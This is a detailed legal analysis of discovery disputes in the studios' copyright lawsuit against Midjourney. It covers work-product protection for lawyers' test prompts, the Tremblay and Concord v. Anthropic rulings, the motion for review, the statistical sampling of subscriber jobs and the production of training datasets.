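Suppose a lawyer types "wise old teacher with a glowing sword" into an image generator 10 times and gets Yoda 9 times. Another lawyer types the same words into a different generator 500 times and gets Yoda once. If each lawyer puts one picture of Yoda in a complaint, the complaints will look identical, even though the first generator drew Yoda on 90% of attempts and the second on 0.2%. Disney and Universal's complaint contains 31 comparisons. At those rates, collecting 31 pictures of Yoda would take about 34 attempts with the first generator and 15,500 with the second.

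A single picture can infringe copyright however many attempts it took, so a low rate would not clear Midjourney. It could still help the company argue that there is little market harm, because few fans would make 500 attempts at a picture instead of buying a poster. It would also support Midjourney's argument that users make the images, and undermine the studios' allegation that the service reproduces their characters "consistently". But if subscribers made 10 million such requests, even a rate of 1 in 500 would mean 20,000 pictures of Yoda.

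The count could also be misleading without the prompts. The second lawyer might have typed vague phrases such as "green alien" 499 times, then typed "Yoda" and got an image of him on the first try. The rate would be 1 in 500, even if the model drew Yoda every time someone asked for him by name.

### Lawyers' thinking and *Tremblay v. OpenAI*

Judge Richlin described the studios' testing as "classic" investigation before a lawsuit. He ruled that the unused prompts and outputs were "core" work product, also called opinion work product, because they would necessarily reveal the lawyers' impressions and legal theories. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains that an opponent can obtain even the less protected kind, fact work product, only if it could not get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

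The main precedent is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. They had prompted ChatGPT to summarize the books and included the summaries in their complaint. OpenAI objected that these results were "cherry-picked" and wanted the unsuccessful tests as well, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* (2024). In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce all the prompts and outputs from their tests before the lawsuit, along with the account details and records of their testing methods. He thought the failed tests and account settings were closer to "bare facts" than to legal opinions.

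District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned that order on 8 August 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her finding that lawyers had written the prompts, which contained their "opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". OpenAI could obtain such material only by showing that the lawyers' thinking was itself an issue in the case and that it had a compelling need for the material, and it had shown neither. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) concludes that courts will probably protect prompts that lawyers write as part of their litigation strategy.

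Some of the prompts the studios published seem to reveal little about their strategy. Any fan might type "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes from the complaint. A complete list would reveal more. If it contained 60 attempts to produce a minor character whom the studios then left out of the complaint, Midjourney could infer that their lawyers thought the claim was weak. The order in which they tried different phrases might show what they were hoping to prove. The studios therefore have a stronger argument for protecting the whole collection than for protecting any one prompt, and their argument for protecting a simple count of the prompts is weaker still.

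Judge Richlin also rejected the idea that publishing some results obliged the studios to disclose the others. He reasoned that every court filing involves choosing which facts to include, so Midjourney's rule would leave almost no work product protected. This reasoning works well for ordinary documents. If a lawyer quotes one email from a file of 500, the other 499 do not change what it says. But a picture from an image generator is more like the result of an experiment with a random element. Its value as evidence of the model's usual behaviour depends on how many times the lawyer repeated the experiment.

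### The terms of service

Midjourney argued that the studios had waived any protection for the prompts by typing them into its service. Its terms make prompts and images public by default and give Midjourney a licence to copy, display and distribute users' inputs. Judge Richlin answered that waiver requires "an act inconsistent with the adversary system", and that testing a product before suing its maker did not qualify.

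A Michigan court used a different test in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a February 2026 decision about a person who used AI tools while representing themselves in a lawsuit. According to the law firm Dechert, the court held that waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one. It found no waiver because AI programs are "tools, not persons". That reasoning easily protects someone who asks a chatbot for help with a case against a builder. It helps the studios less, because the company they were preparing to sue owned the tool and stored their requests.

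The studios can still reasonably answer that Midjourney may have every prompt without knowing which ones came from their lawyers or what the lawyers were trying to establish. Under this reasoning, the studios can refuse to identify their lawyers' prompts, but they cannot object to Midjourney reading its own database.

Whether the prompts were public also depends on the account. Twigger notes in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence* that subscribers can use Midjourney's stealth mode to create images privately. If the lawyers used it, the argument that their prompts were public by default is much weaker, though Midjourney would still have received the prompts.

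### What Midjourney can find for itself

Judge Richlin pointed out that Midjourney was free to investigate the prompts that the studios and their lawyers had submitted. Midjourney's own records should give it a good starting point. According to Twigger, the record of each job includes the prompt, the resulting images, the date and the user's identity. If Midjourney matches a published picture to the job that produced it, it can identify the account and look at the account's other requests.

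This search could miss a lot. A lawyer might have used one account for early experiments and another for the published images, or hired an investigator who subscribed under a different name. Midjourney might also find a suspicious account without being able to prove who used it. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics, Anthropic asked for the investigators' email addresses and usernames to separate their prompts from ordinary users'. The judge had the publishers count their own prompts instead, which gave Anthropic the numbers without identifying the accounts.

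Midjourney can also repeat the tests. It can run a published prompt such as "animated toys" 500 times on the same version of its model and count how many pictures contain characters from *Toy Story*. This would be better evidence of how often the prompt produces those characters than the lawyers' few attempts, but it would not show how many other vague phrases the lawyers had tried before finding one that worked. Still, the ability to repeat the tests weakens any claim that Midjourney has a compelling need for the studios' records, even if the court treats the prompts as facts.

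Midjourney also said that without the unused prompts, the studios could "artificially inflate the universe of allegedly infringing outputs", distort the calculation of damages or present their own test images as subscribers' work. Judge Richlin called the number of unused prompts "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. He noted that the parties were preparing a statistical sample of those subscriber prompts.

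The arithmetic supports him on damages. Even if the lawyers had entered 10,000 prompts they never used, those would equal only 0.05% of 20 million subscriber prompts. The lawyers' share could be larger for an obscure character. If they and subscribers together had entered only 2,000 prompts for that character, 200 from the lawyers would be a tenth of the total, and Midjourney would have good reason to want them removed.

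The comparison with subscriber prompts does not settle how hard it was to get the pictures in the complaints. Subscribers' results may be better evidence of how the service works in practice. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) makes this point about AI copyright cases generally, citing the distinction a British court drew in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* between investigators' tests and what real users did. But the sample in the Midjourney case covers prompts containing keywords linked to particular characters. It would show how often people who typed "Elsa" got Elsa, but would be much less useful for a prompt such as "screencap", which names no character.

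### Counts and prompts in *Concord v. Anthropic*

The rulings in *Concord* offer a possible compromise. The publishers had tested whether Claude would reproduce their lyrics, and Anthropic wanted the attempts that failed. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen gradually allowed more disclosure as it became clearer how the publishers planned to use their tests:

| Date | What the publishers had to disclose |
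|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | Nothing beyond the 4,659 prompt and output records they had already produced |
| 12 October 2025 | Overall figures for their own tests, and counts of their successful and unsuccessful prompts in a random sample of 5 million Claude records |
| By 4 November 2025 | The same counts for about 15,000 records that Anthropic had found with targeted searches |
| 18 December 2025 | More detailed counts, and all prompts and outputs from tests that investigators and client witnesses ran after the lawsuit began |

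In May, Anthropic argued that the publishers' claims about how easily Claude produced lyrics would fail if they had needed "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts" to get them. Judge van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with *Tremblay*, in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), that the undisclosed prompts were work product. She accepted that the publishers had waived some protection by relying on their tests, but thought a demand for every prompt went too far. The publishers had cited the prompts only as examples of infringement, and it was not yet clear what evidence they would use to prove ease of use. She left Anthropic free to make narrower requests later.

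By October 2025, the publishers planned to argue that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics did not work. Judge van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver", according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). If the publishers were going to present cases where the guardrails failed, Anthropic was entitled to know how often they had worked. The publishers later objected that counts from the 15,000 records could mislead because the records were not a random sample. Judge van Keulen ordered the counts anyway, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

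The December ruling went further because the publishers intended to call witnesses who would describe getting lyrics from Claude with prompts that "anyone" could use. Anthropic needed the failed prompts to question these witnesses properly and to check whether they had used jailbreaking (tricks to get around the safeguards). The ruling covered even prompts written by lawyers if an investigator or client witness had used them. The publishers' tests from before the lawsuit remained protected. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that the judge thought statistics would be enough for those tests.

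She summarised the principle by saying that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The two sides disagreed about whether invented lyrics counted as a success, so she ordered a separate count of disputed results. Midjourney and the studios would have the same difficulty deciding whether a picture of a blonde woman in a blue dress showed Elsa.

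The studios ran their tests before suing, so even under the *Concord* rulings Midjourney would probably receive the counts and not the prompts. Midjourney had asked for the "complete set" of prompts and outputs, which is close to the request Judge van Keulen refused in May 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World said it was unclear whether Disney had disclosed how many prompts it took to make the examples in its complaint. Asking for only that number would be a narrower request, and the answer would reveal little about the lawyers' thinking.

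*Concord* also suggests that the studios could lose some protection later. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) warns companies that an investigation protected at first may become open to discovery once they use it as evidence, especially through witnesses. If a studio investigator testifies that Midjourney easily produced images of Darth Vader, the company can make much the same argument as Anthropic did. The studios might avoid this by relying on subscribers' images instead. Hiring an expert to run new tests would be less effective because an expert's prompts are generally open to discovery, according to Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026).

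### Proving how well safeguards work

Tushnet called the June order "directionally wrong" and worries that it makes it harder to find out how hard it was to get an infringing picture from the model. Many people consider this relevant to fair use, because a company that makes copying rare has a better defence. If plaintiffs can publish the attempts that produced infringing pictures and withhold the ones that didn't, a court may underestimate how well a company's safeguards work.

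Tushnet also suggested a solution that would not require lawyers to disclose their prompts. If an AI company presented evidence that it had tried to prevent infringing outputs, the copyright owner would have to do more to show that the safeguards had failed. The owner could do so with subscribers' results or new tests. This would put the first burden on the company, which knows most about its own safeguards, but it would work only if the company had safeguards to describe.

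The publishers in *Concord* claimed that existing safeguards failed, so how often those safeguards worked was directly relevant. The studios' main complaint is that Midjourney chose not to adopt such safeguards. Disney and Universal allege that it had no filter for even their best-known characters, and Warner Bros. alleges that it removed blocks from its video service. The failure rate of the studios' lawyers' prompts is weak evidence about Midjourney's choice not to adopt safeguards, which makes it harder for Midjourney to rely on *Concord*.

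Safeguards could become more important if the studios win their injunction, because the court might then have to decide whether a new filter was good enough. If the studios showed the judge 20 pictures that had got through the filter, it would matter a great deal whether they had made 25 attempts or 25,000.

### The request to Judge Kronstadt

Midjourney raised the issue of the prompts again in its motion for review on 29 June. According to the Ukrainian news report *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026), the company said the studios should disclose all the prompts they had used and the resulting outputs, not only the prompts that led to allegedly infringing images.

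To overturn the refusal, Judge Kronstadt would probably have to treat the prompts as facts that the studios typed into Midjourney's own platform, where they were public by default, rather than as a record of lawyers' thinking. This view has some merit, especially for the outputs, which Midjourney's software made. But Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected a similar distinction in *Tremblay*. Although her decision does not bind Judge Kronstadt, it makes it hard to argue that Judge Richlin made a clear error or a mistake of law by reaching the same conclusion.

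The waiver argument may be more promising because *Tremblay*, at least as the court described the dispute, did not involve terms that made prompts public by default. But Midjourney would still have to explain why it needs the studios to hand over prompts already in its own database. It would answer that objection better by requesting the number of attempts or the names of the accounts than by demanding everything.

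## 29 June 2026: Midjourney's filing and the hearing that followed

On 29 June 2026, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to overturn parts of Judge Richlin's June order. The order had granted Midjourney some information about how the studios trained AI for the public, but Midjourney also wanted their internal records. According to Gizmodo, the request covered training datasets, business plans and board presentations about generative AI. Judge Kronstadt heard both sides on 17 August and questioned the limits Judge Richlin had set. No report of a ruling had appeared by 5 December.

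The filing was also covered outside the legal press. Moon (2026) reported on it in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*, published by the technology site Engadget on 4 July, and Grant wrote about it for The Art Newspaper on 9 July. The studios would give any records to Midjourney's lawyers, not to the court, despite Moon's headline, and probably under a confidentiality order. The public might see only what one side later used in open court.

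### What Midjourney has to show

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 72(a), Judge Kronstadt can change or set aside only those parts of the magistrate judge's June order that are "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law". A finding is clearly erroneous if the reviewing judge is firmly convinced it is a mistake. An order is contrary to law if the magistrate judge applied the wrong legal rule or misapplied the right one.

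A magistrate judge would make a clear error if she refused a request because she thought the search would take 1,000 hours, when both sides had agreed that it would take 10. She would make a mistake of law if she refused because she believed a defendant must prove its defence before collecting evidence for it. But if she decided that a 200-hour search wasn't worth the likely benefit, her ruling would normally stand, even if the district judge would have ordered the search.

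Judge Kronstadt can form his own opinion on Judge Richlin's legal reasons, such as the view that the passage on custom in *Wall Data* does not bind later courts. Judge Richlin's conclusion that internal training records would not be worth the burden of producing them is a judgement call, which is much harder to overturn.

Midjourney's best argument is therefore that distinguishing between public and internal AI was a legal mistake. If Judge Richlin misunderstood why custom matters to fair use, he may also have undervalued the internal records when he weighed them against the burden of finding them. Judge Kronstadt could then reject his conclusion about burden without disputing how long the search would take.

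District judges often leave such orders in place, but not always. On 25 September 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco upheld a magistrate judge's limits on discovery into AI training datasets, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Affirms Limits On Dataset Discovery In AI Copyright Fight* (2025). The judge said courts regularly impose such limits when a request goes beyond the allegations in the complaint. In New York, Judge Stein also left Judge Wang's orders in place. But Judge Martínez-Olguín overturned the order to produce prompts in *Tremblay*.

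The San Francisco judge's reason does not easily apply to Midjourney, which is the defendant and did not write the complaint. In its answer, Midjourney accused Disney and Universal of profiting from AI training practices like its own, and it later said it had reason to believe the two studios had developed or used other models. Its request for training records broadly matches those accusations.

The June order remained in force despite the request for review, because under the Los Angeles court's local rules a magistrate judge's ruling stands unless one of the judges pauses or changes it. The studios therefore still had to produce the records about AI intended for consumers.

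### Public and internal tools

Midjourney argued that there was no basis for treating public and internal uses of AI differently, according to Mealey's. Its lawyer Bobby Ghajar said that if the studios had trained internal tools on unlicensed works, this "equally demonstrates" an industry custom, "even among the studios themselves".

He has a good point, because the copying is the same for private storyboarding software as for a public app. Custom also depends on how often companies do something, so a limit that excludes most of their projects could badly distort the picture.

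Suppose the three studio groups have trained 14 image models between them, two for the public and 12 for their own staff. They used licensed pictures for both public models but unlicensed pictures for nine of the internal ones. Under the June order, Midjourney would learn only about the public models, so the studios would appear to license all their training pictures, even though they had used unlicensed ones for 64% of their models.

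These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a public product is more likely to attract a lawsuit. The studios could answer that if a company pays for pictures it uses publicly but copies those it uses in private, its public behaviour may be the better guide to what it thinks the law allows. Midjourney would have a stronger argument if the internal records showed that managers considered unlicensed training normal and saw no need to hide it.

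### The studios' choice of market evidence

The order also gives Midjourney grounds to complain that the studios can choose the evidence about market harm. The studios must produce documents about AI intended for consumers, where they can most easily argue that Midjourney is taking their customers, but they can withhold any internal records showing, for example, that their staff tried to license training images and found nothing suitable.

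The order limits what Midjourney can demand, but the studios can still volunteer more. For example, if Warner Bros. had paid for the photographs used to train one private tool but copied those used for another without permission, it could hand over the first tool's contract as proof that a licensing market exists and withhold the second tool's records.

The federal rules offer some protection against this. A party generally cannot use evidence at trial that it failed to disclose when required, so Warner Bros. could not surprise Midjourney with the contract in front of a jury. If Warner Bros. disclosed the contract during discovery, Midjourney could go back to Judge Richlin and argue that the studio had itself made internal training relevant. Similarly, the music publishers in *Concord* had to count their failed prompts because they were relying on the successful ones. But Midjourney might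 not know that the other tool existed, and a judge is less likely to order a search based on a guess.

### "Millions of images"

Ghajar also said that if the studios did copy material without a licence, evidence of that copying "goes to the heart of" Midjourney's fair use and unclean hands defences. Grant quotes a more direct accusation from Midjourney, that the studios' "own unlicensed download and copying of millions of images" gave them unclean hands.

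Grant reports no evidence for that figure, and Midjourney also made its argument about industry custom conditional, so the accusation is best treated as unproven. If Midjourney could have identified a particular model and the source of its training images, it could have requested the records for that model alone. Judge Richlin would have found that request much harder to refuse than one for records of everything the studios had done with AI.

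Midjourney also listed "investing in tools that do the same" as conduct it thought would prove a custom. This stretches the argument a long way, because buying shares in a company does not involve copying anyone's pictures. The obvious example is Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI, but Disney apparently never paid the money.

The unclean hands defense requires injury to Midjourney, which even proof of the millions of images might not show. The records would be more useful for the fair use defense, which doesn't require injury.

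### Unsettled law

Midjourney also argued that courts should not restrict evidence too early, because the law on fair use in generative AI is still unsettled. This argument has some practical merit, because the parties gather evidence before trial but an appeals court may not decide which evidence matters until years later. If it then ruled that industry custom was important, the parties might have to reopen the case and search for records of abandoned projects after many of the people who worked on them had left.

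But the same uncertainty could justify almost any request. An email about one animator's experiment with ChatGPT could conceivably matter to a future court, but that is a poor reason to search the email of every animator at three studio groups. The argument works best for records that are cheap to produce. A list of the sources of each model's training images would protect against a later change in the law at little cost, while a search for every discussion of AI would be expensive.

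### The studios' response

By 23 July, both sides had finished their written arguments on the motion for review, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Grant reports that before the June filing, the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer of Jenner & Block, had publicly called Midjourney's efforts a "fishing expedition" meant to distract from its own actions.

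Lawyers use that phrase for a search for evidence that nobody has good reason to think exists. It is partly fair here, because Midjourney had not publicly identified any studio model trained on unlicensed works, and its original request covered nearly everything the studios did with generative AI for images and video. But outsiders can rarely find out how a company trained a private model, so requiring proof first would protect the best-hidden projects.

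Singer also said the studios simply wanted Midjourney "to stop copying their movies and TV shows" and to stop using their characters without authorisation. Gizmodo quotes him as saying any copyright owner would demand this of any infringer, "AI-powered or otherwise".

This is a good answer to the charge that the studios are hypocrites for using AI at all, since a studio can use AI and still sue a company that copies its work. It is a weaker answer to a request for training records. If the studios object to unlicensed copying whatever the technology, then a studio that copied other people's drawings without a license to train its own model would have done what Singer says any owner would try to stop.

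The studios can also rely on Judge Wang's rulings in New York, which Judge Richlin followed. In a passage quoted by Tushnet, Judge Wang wrote that the fair-use factors "do not require" a court to examine whether a copyright owner has used tools from the defendant's industry or done business with other companies in it. If no rule requires a court to examine such evidence, it is difficult to say that Judge Richlin made a legal error by refusing to order it. But the passage doesn't forbid a court to examine it either, so Judge Kronstadt could order more discovery without deciding that Judge Wang was wrong.

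### The hearing on 17 August

At the hearing in Los Angeles, Judge Kronstadt questioned whether the studios should have to turn over more information about their development of AI tools. He suggested that their use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets and to Midjourney's fair-use defence, the Daily Journal reported. His questions show that he took the request seriously, but not how he will rule, because judges often test arguments they later reject.

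His reference to licensing markets gives Midjourney a different argument from the one Judge Richlin had considered. Judge Richlin treated the studios' training records mainly as evidence of industry custom and doubted whether custom had much legal weight. Licensing markets bear on market harm, which the copyright statute requires courts to consider. If training records help show whether such a market exists, Midjourney can ask for them without relying on *Wall Data*.

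The distinction between public and internal AI also makes little sense for this purpose. A photographer who sells a studio the right to train a private tool on her pictures has made a sale, just as she would have if the tool were public. It also makes no difference to her whether the tool can draw Shrek. Judge Kronstadt would therefore have reason to drop both of the June order's main limits, at least for records showing where the studios got their training images and what they paid.

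This reasoning has a gap, because the fourth fair-use factor concerns the market for the works Midjourney copied, which are the studios' films and characters. A studio's contract to buy photographs of castles belongs to a related but separate market, so it would provide little evidence of what an AI company would pay for frames from *Frozen*.

An order based on licensing markets could also hurt Midjourney. If Judge Kronstadt wants evidence about those markets, he may think, unlike Judges Alsup and Chhabria, that lost training fees could count as harm. Midjourney would get more of the studios' records, but it might need them to answer a claim that those two judges would have dismissed.

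### What the internal records could prove

Neither side can be confident that the internal records would help it. Much depends on how a studio obtained the images for each model:

| What the studio did | How the studios could use it | How Midjourney could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for training images | A licensing market exists and has a price | The price may be too high for a model that needs billions of images |
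| Looked for a licence but found none suitable | The studio thought it should get permission | No adequate market existed at the time |
| Copied images without seeking permission | One company's conduct does not show that the images' owners agreed | A major copyright owner treated unlicensed training as acceptable |
| Used only its own films and artwork | A company can build a useful model without unlicensed copying | Only a company with a huge archive could do this |

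A single licensing contract could help both sides. Suppose Universal paid a picture agency $1 million to train a private set-design tool on five million photographs, or 20 cents each. The studios could point to a willing buyer, a willing seller and an agreed price. But at that price, two billion images would cost $400 million, more than Midjourney's reported revenue for 2024. Midjourney could argue that a market that works for a specialised tool does not work for a general image generator.

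The studios could reasonably reply that an agency might charge much less per picture for such a large order, and that Midjourney might be able to build a good model with fewer pictures. They could also reply that a high price does not by itself entitle a company to take something without paying. The contract would be most useful if it led both sides' experts to argue about actual prices instead of whether anyone sells training rights at all.

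Evidence of unpaid copying would embarrass a studio more, but its legal value would depend on the details. If an engineer downloaded 50,000 pictures for a weekend experiment and then deleted them, that would be weak evidence of custom. A studio would find it much harder to argue that the practice was unusual or unauthorised if its senior managers had approved a budget for training on 50 million unlicensed pictures and artists had then used the model on several films. The approval and the list of data sources would matter more than thousands of emails about how well the model worked.

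Even if Midjourney wins everything it has asked for, attorney–client privilege might keep some of the most revealing documents secret. Privilege would normally protect a lawyer's warning to a studio's managers that unlicensed training was illegal. Midjourney might therefore learn that a studio had copied the pictures, but not whether the studio thought it was allowed to.

A finding that no studio had trained on outside works without permission would remove most of the factual basis for Midjourney's argument from the studios' own training practices and support Singer's description of the request as a fishing expedition. The studios' resistance is poor evidence that they have something to hide, because they might simply object to the expense of searching for the records or to disclosing the business plans in them.

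### The wait for a decision

PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), dated 17 October, does not mention a decision on the motion for review. By 5 December, 110 days after the hearing, neither the legal press nor the sites that follow AI copyright lawsuits appeared to have reported one. They could have missed a brief order, but several had covered the earlier stages of the dispute.

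If Judge Kronstadt agrees with Midjourney, he doesn't have to grant everything it asked for. He could send the question back to Judge Richlin with instructions to reconsider the request for internal AI records in light of licensing markets. Or he could change the order himself and require the studios to list, for every image or video model they have trained, where the training images came from and which ones they paid for.

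Such a list would cover most of what matters to custom and licensing without searching every department's emails or every employee's prompts. Midjourney would not get the board presentations, but it could ask for more if the list showed that a studio had copied pictures without a licence.

The Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence on 29 September, after the hearing. That decision does not bind Judge Kronstadt, but either side could bring it to his attention. New facts are harder to add, because a district judge reviewing a discovery order normally considers only the evidence the magistrate judge had. Midjourney would probably have to make a new request to use Disney's November announcement about custom Adobe models.

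Judge Kronstadt also had to decide Midjourney's challenge to the contributory infringement claim. According to Mealey's, Midjourney argued that the claim failed under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* because there was no evidence that Midjourney had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. A win on that motion would narrow the lawsuit but not end the dispute over the studios' records, because the studios would still be suing Midjourney for its own copying and Midjourney would still need fair use as a defence.

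## July to December 2026: the evidence Midjourney must hand over

While Midjourney waited for a decision on the studios' AI records, it agreed to hand over a great deal of its own evidence. In August and September 2026, Judge Richlin approved three agreements between the two sides. Two cover samples of what subscribers made with prompts mentioning the studios' characters, and the third covers all the images and videos Midjourney used to train its recent models.

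### How the samples work

Nobody could review every image in Midjourney's database, so the parties agreed on how to sample it. Twigger describes two orders. The first, entered on 10 August, covers private jobs, which subscribers created in stealth mode. The second, which Judge Richlin approved on 12 August, covers public jobs and uses almost the same procedure.

The parties drew up a list of keywords for each character or set of related characters. For each list, Midjourney must:

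1. search its database for every job that matches the keywords;
2. remove repeated entries for the same job;
3. apply a function called SHA-256 to each job's identifier;
4. sort the results from lowest to highest and produce the first 385 jobs.

If a search finds fewer than 385 jobs, Midjourney must produce all of them.

SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any text into a number of up to 78 digits. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Sorting jobs by these numbers shuffles them in a way that anyone can repeat. Midjourney can't swap an embarrassing picture of Elsa for a harmless one, because the replacement's number would be too high to be selected.

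The orders also define what counts as a duplicate. If 10,000 subscribers type the same prompt, Midjourney must count 10,000 jobs. A job that matches the keywords for both Iron Man and Captain America stays in both groups.

Midjourney must supply more than 20 pieces of information about each job, including the prompt, the outputs, the date and the user's subscription plan. Some of these show whether its systems flagged, hid or published the result. If Midjourney's software flagged a picture for showing Batman and the service published it anyway, the studios would have good evidence that Midjourney could recognise the character. A flag for nudity or violence would be much weaker evidence of that.

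Another field identifies the earlier job, if any, that a subscriber developed the picture from. A long chain of revisions could help Midjourney by supporting its argument that users shape the images.

### Checking the samples

Responsible staff at Midjourney must sign a certification that the company followed the agreed method. Midjourney must also give the studios a list of every eligible job's identifier and SHA-256 value, without the prompts or pictures. The studios can sort the list themselves and confirm that they received the right 385 jobs. Twigger had never seen a sampling order require such a list.

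The list also shows how many jobs are in each group, which the studios need to turn a percentage into a total. But they can't use it to prove that the keyword search was complete. If the search missed 50,000 jobs, those jobs would be absent from both the list and the sample. The studios would notice only if they already knew of a job that should have been there, perhaps from Midjourney's public gallery.

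Within 30 days, Midjourney had to give the studios a report on every public job that matched the keywords, with all the agreed information except the images and videos. The studios can ask for the files from particular jobs if the web links no longer work. For private jobs, they get only the samples and the lists of identifiers, though they can ask the court for more.

The parties still disagree about whether some characters belong in the lawsuit. The public order lists these characters separately, and Midjourney must produce the jobs involving them only if the court includes them or the parties agree.

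### Why the samples contain 385 jobs

The number comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here, n is the sample size and e is the margin of error, which the parties set at five percentage points, or 0.05. z depends on the confidence level they want, and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that level, about 19 out of 20 samples drawn this way would give a range containing the true percentage.

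The remaining term, p, is the share of jobs that actually show the character. Nobody knows this in advance, so statisticians use 0.5, which requires the largest sample. The calculation is then:

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16

Rounding up gives a sample of 385 jobs. The size of the group hardly changes this number. A correction for small groups would reduce it to 370 for a group of 10,000 jobs, but a group of 50 million would still need 385.

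This works well when most of the jobs show the character. If experts found Darth Vader in 270 of 385 jobs, they could estimate that he appears in about 70% of the group, with a range of roughly 65% to 75%. In a group of 10 million jobs, that would be between 6.5 million and 7.5 million.

Sampling works less well when the character is rare in the search results. Suppose the keyword for Warner Bros.' superhero the Flash is "flash", and the search finds 10 million jobs, mostly requests for photographs taken with a camera flash. If only 8 of the 385 sampled jobs show the superhero, the estimate is about 2.1%. Subtracting five points would give a negative percentage, so statisticians use a method designed for small shares, such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of about 1.1% to 4.0%, or roughly 106,000 to 405,000 jobs.

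The highest figure in that range is nearly four times the lowest. The studios would need a sample of around 18,000 jobs to estimate the total to within about 10%. Choosing better keywords, such as "the Flash superhero", would take much less work, but those would miss subscribers who typed only "Flash running".

Minerva26 illustrates the problem with an example from document review, in which a sample containing eight relevant documents gives a range of 35% to 97%. That range does not apply to the share of the whole sample that is relevant. But the experts could face similar uncertainty if they asked a further question about the eight pictures of the Flash, such as how many were parodies. If six were, the best estimate would be that 75% of all such pictures were parodies, with a range of about 35% to 97%.

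The parties agreed that experts may use the samples to estimate totals, and that neither side will argue the samples are unrepresentative. Midjourney can still deny that a particular picture infringes copyright. It can probably also argue that an estimate is too imprecise to be useful, because even a properly drawn sample can leave a wide range of possible totals.

The totals will matter little for statutory damages, which depend on the number of works infringed. But the difference between 106,000 and 405,000 pictures of the same character could greatly change estimates of Midjourney's profits from that character or of the harm to the market for official images.

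### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

OpenAI had to produce a much larger sample in the New York lawsuits. It had kept tens of billions of records of ChatGPT's outputs. In July 2025, the news publishers asked the court to make OpenAI produce 120 million of them, then accepted its offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million for keywords and hand over only the records that matched.

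On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to Minerva26, the court considered logs relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence even if they contained none of the publishers' work. It also found that removing identifying details, limiting the sample and keeping it confidential protected users' privacy well enough.

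Under that reasoning, the studios could have asked for a random sample of everything Midjourney's subscribers made. Midjourney avoided this by agreeing to keyword groups before anyone collected the data. It can still use its own records to show that most images are unrelated to the studios.

A sample of 20 million logs is far better than one of 385 for finding rare events. If one ChatGPT log in 100,000 reproduced a newspaper article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, while one of 385 would almost certainly contain none. But Minerva26 points out that the publishers had no way to check how OpenAI chose the 20 million logs. If the selection was biased, the sample's size would not correct the bias.

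### The training data

The third agreement gives the studios direct evidence for their claim that Midjourney copied their works to train its models. Before that, they relied mainly on how closely Midjourney's outputs resembled their characters and on David Holz's interviews.

On 29 September 2026, Judge Richlin approved a procedure covering the image models from v4 to v8 and the video model. PayAuthors reports that Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the training images and videos, then transfer a complete copy to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. Midjourney will have no access to it. The copy must include captions and any embedding vectors that Midjourney kept. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that represents what is in an image, and similar images have similar vectors. An expert could use the vectors to find pictures of Elsa even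 if the captions don't name her.

Midjourney must also provide an inventory and a declaration under penalty of perjury that it has left nothing out. Whoever signs the declaration must be available for questioning under oath. If Midjourney follows this procedure, it will have met its duty to produce the datasets.

Experts could compare the images with frames from *Frozen* to find out whether Midjourney trained on the film itself, on posters or on fan art, which would help identify the works it copied. Midjourney might say, as it did in its joint report with Disney and Universal, that the studios' characters appear in only a small share of its training images. That would not help it much on the third fair-use factor, because if Midjourney copied an entire poster, it used the whole work, however many other pictures its dataset contained.

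The procedure follows from Midjourney's choice in November 2025 to produce the data instead of writing out a full answer to a written question. Federal Rule 33(d) lets a party answer with business records if the other side could find the answer in them about as easily.

Midjourney and the studios will share the cost of transferring and storing the data. In the visual artists' lawsuit, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Midjourney said its datasets were petabytes in size, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025). Midjourney compared one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, to 13.3 years of high-definition video.

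Copying one petabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take a little over nine days. Storing it would cost $20,000 a month, or $10,000 for each side, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. These costs are significant but manageable in a lawsuit of this size.

### Midjourney's resistance in *Andersen*

Judge Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had sided with Midjourney and refused the artists' request for its non-LAION datasets, mainly because their copyright claims against Midjourney were about images in the LAION datasets. She also thought the artists could learn the size and sources of the other datasets by asking a written question.

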